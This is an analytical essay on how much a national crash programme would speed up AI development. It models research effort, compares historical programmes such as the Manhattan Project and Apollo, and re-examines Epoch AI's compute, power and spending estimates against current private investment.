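Moore's law gives rough values for the model. Research effort grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, so n is about 0.067 a year. With chip density doubling every two years, g is about 0.35. If λ = 1, then β is about 0.19, which means that each doubling of density took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the model implies that density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, instead of about three-million-fold. Chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as real chips were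 in 1991.

This assumes that progress depended on effort, which the wartime evidence only partly supports. But it shows how far a trend could fall short even if no one abandoned it. If research spending had stayed level after adjusting for wages, the industry would have been more than twenty years behind.

### What a tenfold push would gain

Now suppose that a programme multiplies research effort by k from today onwards, and keeps it k times as high as it would otherwise have been. Since g is the growth rate of A, the model can be rewritten as

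d(A^β)/dt = βθL^λ

The right-hand side contains only effort and constants, so the level of technology depends on the total effort that people have put in so far. Let effort without the programme grow as e^(nt). A milestone that would have arrived after T years now arrives after S years, when the larger effort has added up to the same total:

e^(λnT) − 1 = k^λ·(e^(λnS) − 1)

For a distant milestone the two 1s hardly matter, and the equation simplifies to e^(λn(T − S)) = k^λ. Taking logarithms gives the years gained:

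T − S = ln(k)/n

The gain is always smaller for nearer milestones, so ln(k)/n is the most that the push can achieve. This limit doesn't depend on θ, λ or β, so in the long run it doesn't matter how quickly ideas get harder to find or how much researchers duplicate one another's work. As with effective compute, the limit is the time that effort would have taken to grow k-fold without the push.

For a tenfold push, ln(k) is about 2.3. If effort was already growing by 4% a year, close to the American average since the 1930s, the push gains up to 2.3/0.04, or about 58 years. If effort was already quadrupling every year, n is ln(4), or about 1.39, and the same push gains at most 1.7 years.

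The full equation also gives the gain for milestones at various distances, here with λ = 1:

| Milestone due without the push in | Years gained if effort grows 4% a year | Years gained if effort quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 17 | 1.7 |
| 100 years | 54 | 1.7 |

The push brings nearly all the advances expected in the slow-growing field forward to the next few years, but it makes little difference in the fast-growing field to advances more than a couple of years away.

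Wright's law gives the same limit if n is the growth rate of total production rather than of research. If only half of the fall in costs comes from experience, as in the wartime data, the push gains half as much time, up to 29 years in the first case and about 0.8 years in the second.

A technological trend can depend completely on effort and still gain very little from a programme, if ordinary competition is already increasing the effort fast enough. So evidence that Moore's law depended on effort does not imply that reaching a singularity must take a special effort. AI looks much more like a trend that competition is already driving than one that needs a programme. Aschenbrenner put the growth of training compute at about threefold a year, and if that is a fair measure of effort, a tenfold push would gain at most 2.1 years.

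### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the push never ends, but crash programmes usually do end. Suppose effort quadruples every year and a programme multiplies it by ten for one year. At the end of that year, the technology is about a year and a half ahead of schedule. Four years later, it is only about a week ahead, because normal effort has grown so much that the extra work adds little to the total. A short push in a fast-growing field is therefore useful only for a goal that it can reach before it stops.

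Research spending can also grow faster than effective research effort. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and a shortage of talent to do more harm when someone tries to double research in a single year than when it grows gradually. If a tenfold budget bought only three times the effective effort, because wages rose sharply and the best people already worked in the field, the limits would fall to about 27 years and 0.8 years.

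Some milestones also don't depend smoothly on total effort, because everyone is waiting for a missing idea, a new factory or a long experiment. A programme could do better than the formula predicts if existing effort is badly coordinated. SEMATECH may be an example, since it spent little and mostly helped companies agree on a schedule.

The most important assumption is that baseline effort keeps growing at the same rate. No industry can quadruple its effort every year for long, because after ten years it would need a million times as much. A push saves more time when baseline growth is slower. If effort grew by 20% a year, a tenfold push could save more than twelve years. If effort stopped growing, there would be no fixed limit on the time saved, and with λ = 1 a tenfold push would achieve a milestone in five years instead of fifty. Someone who expects private spending on AI to stall soon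 therefore has a much better argument for a national programme than someone who expects it to keep growing rapidly.

The formula also treats effort as an outside input supplied by people. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, better technology increases the effort, and a small head start might grow instead of levelling off.

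## What past crash programmes achieved

People who want a national AI programme usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which both reached goals that had looked many years away. Government crash programmes in energy, cancer research and machine intelligence have achieved much less. How much time a programme saves depends on what its builders already know when they start, and on whether others would have done the work anyway.

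### The atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that it might make a bomb possible. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an American bomb in January 1942. Officials first expected the project to cost about $148 million and take until 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. It cost $2.2 billion, nearly fifteen times as much, and the first test came in July 1945.

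The physicists understood the principle, but they had not shown that it worked until December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's group achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt gave the project final approval the same month. Most of the remaining work was industrial, because a bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium in quantities that nobody had ever made. The army didn't know which fuel would be ready first, so it built plants for both at once. In 1944, tests showed that the simple gun design intended for plutonium would fail. The Los Alamos laboratory switched to a much harder design for plutonium, and because the army had pursued both fuels, the project still had the uranium bomb as a fallback.

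Germany is the closest comparison. Its physicists started from the same discovery, but in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The scientists carried on with a tiny fraction of the American budget and still had no self-sustaining reaction when the war ended. Money wasn't the only difference, since Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists and Allied bombers were hitting its industry. But the German case suggests that knowing the principle was not enough to build a bomb.

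The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Both countries learned from the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union partly through spies, and both ran state programmes of their own, so these dates don't show what would have happened without the project. No company had a reason to build an atomic bomb, since only a government would have bought one. The bomb is therefore one of the few technologies for which a deliberate push may have been necessary.

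### Six years to the Moon

Apollo has a better baseline, because officials wrote down when they expected a landing before President Kennedy decided to hurry. NASA's *Long Range Plan of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1959) put a crewed flight to the Moon "beyond 1970". A year later the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) concluded that a landing was possible only in about 1975, after a further $26–38 billion. Kennedy set his end-of-decade deadline in May 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, about six years ahead of the panel's date. (NASA had first aimed for 1967, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*.)

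NASA gained much of that time by overlapping work that the panel had expected it to do in sequence. The panel assumed that Nova, the giant rocket for the landing, would be developed seven years behind the smaller Saturn. After Kennedy's speech, NASA began work on its Moon rocket while it was still testing the first Saturns. It also avoided the need for Nova by deciding in 1962 to use a single large Saturn to send a spacecraft into orbit around the Moon, and a small lander for the last part of the trip. The panel had described three routes, but not this one. The programme cost $19.4 billion, less than the panel's lowest estimate for a landing, although the two sums don't cover exactly the same work.

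NASA also accepted more risk. The panel had wondered whether 16 flights of an improved Saturn would be enough before it carried astronauts, but NASA put a crew on the third flight of the much larger Saturn V. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and no American crew flew again until October 1968.

Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, report that NASA's combined staff and contractor workforce grew from about 41,000 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965. This tenfold increase is like the one in the effort model.

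The six years are the difference between a fast programme and a slow one, because the panel's date of 1975 already assumed tens of billions of dollars of government money. President Eisenhower, who received the report, reportedly refused to "hock his jewels" to send people to the Moon. If his successor had also refused, the landing might have come much later than 1975. On the other hand, the panel doubted that science justified sending people into space at all, so its date may have been too pessimistic. It also called its own projections beyond 1970 crude.

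### The same money, spent on energy

At its peak, Apollo took about 0.4% of US GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. The figure of 0.8% that Epoch AI uses covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service compared both programmes with the energy research that the United States paid for after the oil embargo of 1973, in 2008 dollars:

| Programme | Total cost | Years | Average per year | Peak share of GDP |
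|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy technology, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.1% |

In those six years the government spent as much per year on energy technology as it had on Apollo. President Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge the country would face in his listeners' lifetimes, apart from preventing war. But the results were disappointing. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to back large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

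The Congressional Research Service attributes much of the difference to the programmes' goals and customers. A bomb or a Moon landing either works or it doesn't, and the government wanted both badly enough to ignore the price. New energy technology had to be clean, reliable and cheap enough for private buyers to choose it over oil. When oil prices fell, the results of several years of good engineering could lose their value.

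Cancer research had a clear goal and strong demand for treatments, but researchers didn't know how to reach that goal. In 1971 President Nixon asked for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" to defeat the disease. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising for another twenty years. It is now about a third below its peak, a great achievement but hardly the result of a crash programme.

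### The genome project and its rival

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and fifteen years to read the three billion letters of human DNA. Biologists had known how to read DNA since the 1970s, but the method was far too slow and expensive for a whole genome, so the project mostly had to make a known process cheaper.

In May 1998, when the Human Genome Project had read only a small part of the genome, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence all of it in three years for about $300 million. Within months the public project moved its own deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft much sooner. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its work complete in April 2003, at a cost of about $2.7 billion.

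The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its original plan, probably in large part because of competition from a commercial rival, Celera. Faster sequencing machines, which both sides used, also helped. But Celera drew on the public project's data, which anyone could download for free, so its $300 million effort doesn't show what a company could have done alone.

Of these programmes, the Human Genome Project looks most like a state AI programme would today, because private firms were able and willing to do the same work. It is also the hardest to credit with a specific number of years saved, because without the public project Celera would have started later or had to collect much more data itself.

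### Two attempts at machine intelligence

Governments have tried to build intelligent machines on a deadline before. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate between languages. The engineers relied on logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from stored facts and rules, and designed special parallel machines to run it quickly.

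The ministry spent roughly $400 million. The engineers built their parallel machines, which ran logic programs fast but couldn't hold a conversation, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. By 1992, ordinary workstations had improved so much that special hardware offered little advantage. The ministry eventually gave the software away.

The project alarmed Washington. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. DARPA chose three demonstrations: a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It expected advances in chips, vision, speech and reasoning to arrive in time for all three.

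The autonomous vehicle built under DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative could follow a road slowly in good conditions, but it never became reliable enough for a battlefield. In the late 1980s, new managers at DARPA decided that programs built from handwritten rules would not get much further, so they cut funding for AI and put more into fast computers. The initiative still produced useful work in parallel computing and speech recognition. In 1989, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, partly funded by DARPA, trained a small neural network to steer a van from camera images, an approach much closer to today's AI than most of the original plan.

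Both programmes came too early to build anything like today's language models, because the computers of the time were too weak, but the hardware did not rule out smaller neural networks. For $1 billion, DARPA could have bought about 65 Cray-2 supercomputers, the fastest machines of 1985, at roughly $15 million each. Running at full speed, they would have needed about five million years to train GPT-4. But AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took only about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, which the same machines could in theory have done in six weeks.

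A programme that had chosen neural networks, and had somehow collected the million labelled photographs that AlexNet was trained on, might have produced one part of modern AI twenty years earlier. But nobody in 1983 had good reason to choose neural networks. The planners in Tokyo and Washington lacked computing power and didn't know which method to use it on, so a larger budget would probably have funded more work on the wrong method.

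### The programmes people forget

In March 1961, two months before asking Congress for a Moon landing, Kennedy cancelled a fifteen-year attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. It had cost about $1 billion, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Few people now cite it when they argue about crash programmes. The Manhattan Project and Apollo alone are a sample chosen for success, and nobody has a complete list of attempts from which to calculate a success rate.

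Governments also tend to approve these programmes when the technology already looks promising. Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb programme after a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. NASA's planners had made a Moon landing their long-term goal two years before Kennedy did. These programmes moved fast partly because of good timing, which a government can't reproduce just by spending the same share of GDP.

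The response to COVID-19 shows that even when a crash programme succeeds, progress without it can be faster than people expect. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, the most successful part of the American response, and notes that officials explicitly modelled it on the Manhattan Project. The government backed several vaccines at once and paid for factories before the trials had finished. Regulators authorized the first vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But that vaccine came from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, and Pfizer had taken no development money from Warp Speed, only a promise to buy the doses. The programme may have done little to speed up the first vaccine, but it probably helped to produce more vaccines and get them to people sooner.

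### What was left when the money stopped

In the effort model, the lead from a short push soon fades if ordinary effort is growing quickly. Two groups of economists have measured the lasting effects of large programmes and found different results.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that paid firms and universities to work on radar, penicillin, rockets and the early stages of the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat collected records of all of the agency's more than 2,200 contracts, which were worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

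Gross and Sampat sorted patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compared clusters that received a lot of wartime money with clusters that received none. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year. Later government funding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Firms and inventors moved to places where others were already working, and new firms started there. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents in 1960 were ten times their pre-war level.

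This is good evidence that a temporary push can have lasting effects on where people invent and what they invent. It is weaker evidence that the country invented more overall, since some of the activity may have moved from other counties. Gross and Sampat also found that American patenting grew faster after the war than foreign patenting in the same technologies, but the war had devastated much of Europe and Japan, which may explain part of the gap.

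Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found that the space race had only modest economic effects. NASA hired firms that were already good at this kind of work and might have grown anyway, so Kantor and Whalley needed a way to identify local industries well placed to win space contracts without relying on NASA's choices. They took descriptions of Soviet space technology from declassified CIA reports and searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. They then compared the growth of the well-placed industries with that of others up to 1992.

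The two economists said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the well-placed industries grew by 35% to 50% relative to the others. But other industries nearby didn't benefit, productivity hardly improved, and each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents of output. Kantor said the space race combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas".

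That result is disappointing for anyone who hopes a moonshot will make the whole economy more inventive, though it is consistent with Apollo's six-year gain. The two studies' findings may differ because the wartime agency supported dozens of young fields with many civilian uses, whereas NASA focused on reaching the Moon. A narrow goal makes a deadline easier to meet but probably produces fewer lasting benefits.

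### Which of these conditions AI meets

James Conant, who helped run the wartime research agency, wrote that research in a crisis must draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". Gross and Sampat agree, and think the Manhattan Project may be a useful model only for certain kinds of problem. In their paper *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, they also warn against generalizing too freely from the war.

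AI is in a much better position now than in 1983. Developers have a method that works, and they know that models generally become more capable when trained with more computation. But while physicists in 1942 could roughly estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, nobody can calculate how large a training run would produce a superhuman AI researcher, or whether a larger run would be enough.

Crash programmes are well suited to many of the remaining obstacles, such as building data centres and power stations. Companies already overcome some of these very quickly. Epoch AI notes that Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive. But Epoch AI also points out that developers have to run smaller experiments before they risk a very large training run, and that these take time however many chips the developers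 own. It suspects that such delays help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected.

A national programme might do worse than the present industry at pursuing several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project funded two bomb fuels, and several AI companies now pursue their own designs, although most use similar methods. Pooling their chips would allow one very large training run, but it would also mean relying more on a single design, as Japan did in 1982. A programme would probably have to give up some scale to avoid that.

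The goal is also vaguer. Everyone could see whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come home, but experts don't agree on what would count as AGI. A programme could choose a more specific goal, such as OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher, though its managers would still have to decide how much human help to allow.

### Critics of the Manhattan analogy

The comparison with the Manhattan Project has become common in Washington. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons quotes this remark in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme would leave it less time.

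One difference Gibbons stresses is that only the president can order an American nuclear strike, whereas the heads of a few companies decide when to release AI models, which large numbers of people can then use for harm. She grants that the analogy is useful as a warning about giving so much responsibility to single individuals. Her point about release also weakens the case for a race. The United States kept its bombs under guard, but a country that wins a race to build an AI model and then sells access to it gives its rivals a good deal to study.

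The historian Adam Tooze objects on economic grounds to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In a newspaper column that appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), he calls the project a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the commercial technology behind search engines and advertising.

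The analogy between AI development and the Manhattan Project can be useful without being complete. Epoch AI uses "AI Manhattan Project" to mean a project that the government starts, that pools private computing resources, and that spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This definition doesn't depend on whether today's executives resemble Robert Oppenheimer. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita takes the analogy further in *Why would anyone build it?* (2026). He studies the history of the bomb to learn why people build something they consider extremely dangerous, and finds that some of the crucial dynamics are the same for AI. He concludes that if superintelligent AI is feasible, people will very probably build it.

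That answer is a good reply to Gibbons and Tooze if they mean that we can learn nothing from history about a large AI programme. But it doesn't remove the difference that matters most for timing, which Tooze identifies while writing about something else. In 1942 no investors were waiting to finance an atomic bomb, so the government's $2.2 billion paid for work that would otherwise hardly have happened. Investors already spend enormous sums on AI, so a government that started a programme now would be competing with them for the same chips and engineers, or taking over projects already under way.

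## How much a national programme would add to what companies already spend

Epoch AI made its two-year estimate for an American national project in July 2025, based on a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. The largest training run known at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, was 500 times smaller. Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways, one starting from money and the other from chips.

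### From dollars to a training run

The first calculation starts with the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year, which gives 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in its simplest form. Epoch AI makes four adjustments. Only 80% of the money buys hardware. Each dollar buys 30% more computation every year, so three years of spending are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 years at the starting price. Chips in a training run manage only about 40% of the arithmetic they are capable of. Finally, training with less precise numbers doubles their speed. The full calculation is

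0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The arithmetic is right, and the adjustments nearly cancel out.

The second calculation projects Nvidia's sales to American companies up to 2027 and gives computing power equal to 27 million H100s. Epoch AI says these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which looks too high. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so with the same 40% utilisation and the same doubling for lower precision, the total is about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The error hardly matters, because the corrected total almost matches the headline figure.

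More importantly, the second calculation counts chips that companies were going to buy anyway. Epoch AI points out that the Apollo-sized budget roughly matches those expected purchases. So the project in this estimate gets ahead by pooling the country's hardware for one model, and adds little to the hardware the country would have had without it.

The two-year gain is also slightly overstated. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the middle of 2029, about a year and a half after the project's date. Epoch AI now estimates that growth since 2020 has been roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach the same size around the end of 2028, which would cut the gain to a year. The gain is nearly two years only if we assume the slower trend and use the uncorrected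 figure of 3 × 10²⁹.

Epoch AI thinks that pooling chips alone would gain the project about one year. The project would have four to five times the computation of the largest single developer, and computation takes about a year to grow that much on trend. The rest of the gain would come from devoting a larger share of the pooled chips to a single training run.

### The electricity estimate

Epoch AI calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. This number has a more serious problem.

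A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so 27 million chips would draw about 34 GW. After adding 10% for cooling and other overheads and allowing for newer chips that use less power, the total is about 18.5 GW. Epoch AI then seems to have multiplied this by the 40% utilisation figure, since 18.5 × 0.4 = 7.4. But utilisation measures how much useful arithmetic a chip does. A chip at 40% utilisation spends much of its time moving data and still draws most of its rated power.

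OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts their computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 29 GW. Chips bought in 2026 and 2027 will be more efficient, so 18.5 GW is plausible, but 7.4 GW is implausibly low.

The correction changes one of Epoch AI's conclusions. Epoch AI argued that power wouldn't hold the project back, because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would cover the original estimate of 7.4 GW, but less than half of the corrected 18.5 GW. Epoch AI also suggested expanding the planned sites at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania with power requisitioned from nearby plants. It estimated that this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.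 With the corrected figure, it would take about 10% of Texas's or 29% of Pennsylvania's.

A single site on this scale now looks unachievable by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest operating AI data centre has about 1 GW of power for its computers, and the largest one under construction should have about 2.3 GW when Microsoft finishes it in 2028. The project could still split a training run between many sites. Epoch AI chose a single site because it is the hardest case for power.

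### The baseline has overtaken the budget

Since July 2025, companies have raised their spending far above the $244 billion budget in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is roughly four times that budget and equal to about 3% of American GDP.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates from investor reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend an Apollo-sized annual budget in three and a half months. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, which Chang (2026) calculates in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* is nearly three times the level of two years ago. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely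 in 2027. Some of the money goes to other things. For example, only about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion for the quarter went to its cloud business, though that business alone spends at close to the Apollo rate.

Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, forecast in 2024 that total AI investment would be about $500 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion by 2027. Companies are about a year ahead of that forecast. He also expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to match a million H100s and need about 1 GW, which is very close to what the biggest sites now have. These forecasts covered what companies would do by themselves, before any government project.

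If a government now added $244 billion a year to the $1 trillion, an Apollo programme's worth of extra money, it would multiply spending by 1.24. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. At that rate, the extra money would put the industry ahead by at most ln(1.24)/ln(2.5), or 0.24 years, which is less than three months.

Even that assumes the money buys additional chips, and suppliers are already struggling. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026. If a government entered this market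 with a quarter of a trillion dollars, a good deal of the money would go towards bidding up prices. Epoch AI acknowledged that its 2025 estimate left out price effects, which are surely more important now.

A government also couldn't easily get ahead by building its own data centres. A 1 GW AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a year's budget of $244 billion would buy about 6.4 GW. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI plans to have at least 10 GW in 2027. The government would therefore be spending a year's budget to match one company, which would have added more capacity by the time the government finished building.

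### Who has the chips

To get well ahead, a national programme would therefore have to take over chips that companies already use. Its lead would depend on how widely those chips are spread among companies. Epoch AI estimates what each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The shares below are based on an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
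|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The world total is uncertain because nobody knows how long chips sit in warehouses before they start running. If the delay is six months instead of three, only about 12 million chips were running and each share rises by a third.

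Together the five companies had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year, so merging all five would put the combined project about eleven months ahead of where OpenAI would have been. A government could go further and seize every AI chip in the country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. That would be about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, 6.6 times OpenAI's total, for a gain of about sixteen months. Epoch AI's estimate that pooling would gain one year falls between these two figures and still looks reasonable.

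However, those chips are already in use. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its customers, who now number around a billion. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them. Taking the chips that serve customers would also cut off the revenue that helps to pay for new ones. A programme could instead pool only the half used for research. If the other developers split their chips in the same way, the programme would still have 3.5 times OpenAI's research computing, but it would have to combine five sets of experiments into one.

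The gain from pooling will also shrink if the leading companies' computing power keeps growing faster than everyone else's. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and grow a third faster than the total. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they split that 80% equally, a programme that seized every chip on Earth would have only two and a half times as much computing power as either company had before. Companies are already doing some pooling by contract. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

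### Large runs and slow experiments

Companies could already train much larger models than they are known to have trained. The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The biggest sites now have around a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's figures and projections. On the same assumptions as before, such a site could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, fourteen times Grok 4's total. Some laboratories have probably done larger runs without publishing the details, but they have also had good reasons to use their chips for other things.

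One reason is that a very large run is a gamble on a training method. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saying that developers want to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before they commit. Grok 4 is an example of the risk, because its developers trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

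A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Developers normally scale up that much in several steps, waiting for the results of each before they plan the next. This waiting is Epoch AI's strongest reason for doubting its own estimate, because a government can't eliminate it with money or authority.

Its other main caveat is that a war over Taiwan could cut off the programme's supply of chips. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, does most of its manufacturing on the island. A confrontation with China is also one of the likelier reasons for the US government to launch an emergency programme, so the programme could lose its chip supply just as it started.

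### Lead times

Where money can buy more hardware, it can't always buy it quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long developers have to wait for computing power at different levels of investment:

| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
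| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. A chip factory takes longest because builders need permits, then about three years for construction, and then time to raise the proportion of chips that work. The machines inside it come largely from one Dutch company, ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. If a programme ordered a new factory in January 2027, it would get its first large batches of chips in 2031 or 2032. For anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers before then, new factories add nothing to the estimate of what a programme would gain.

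Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of computing power soon, and to push the first trillion-dollar cluster back from about 2030 to about 2035. So far companies have done better than that, and ordinary competition has shortened some of the delays that people had hoped a national programme would shorten. Growth in newly sold computing power fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since. Epoch AI (2025) also found that builders can finish gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Its lead-time estimates had Meta's Hyperion site ready in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it in 2028.

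### What only a government can do

A government has some powers that companies lack. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require suppliers to fill its orders first. It used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating. But a priority order moves a gas turbine from one buyer to another without producing a second turbine. If the buyer who loses out is another AI company, the order concentrates the country's AI resources without adding to them.

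Government orders that divert supplies from other industries to AI would add to what companies can already buy. Situational Awareness estimated in 2024 that AI chips used less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, with phones and computers taking much of the rest. It projected that the AI share would reach about a quarter by 2026, which would still leave plenty to divert. But high-speed memory may be scarcer. It now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, and more wafers from TSMC wouldn't help a company that can't get enough memory.

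Permits are probably the most useful thing a government controls. Federal environmental reviews took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, longer than it takes to build most of the projects under review. Aschenbrenner called the barriers to a huge American build-out "entirely self-made" and thought gas-fired plants could be built in about two years if the authorities allowed it. I suspect he's mostly right about permits, though turbines and transmission lines also take time. But Congress could speed up permits for everyone without a national AI project, and companies would then build faster on their own.

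Public money is most useful where private investors hesitate. A chipmaker that builds factories for a boom can go bankrupt if the boom ends before they open, and Aschenbrenner complained that TSMC was planning for AI to grow by "only" 50% a year. A government could guarantee to buy the output, much as Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine factories before the trials had finished. Because chip factories take so long to build, the government would have to give the guarantee years before anyone needed the chips.

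Aschenbrenner's main reason for a national project is security, which is a separate matter from speed. Guarded sites and vetted staff don't make research faster and may well slow it down.

### Is the race itself the deliberate push?

Given these sums, one could argue that companies are already making the deliberate push. Their spending is several times larger, relative to American GDP, than that of Apollo or the Manhattan Project at its peak. It is also more than a cautious business would spend. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that’s not the world that we live in".

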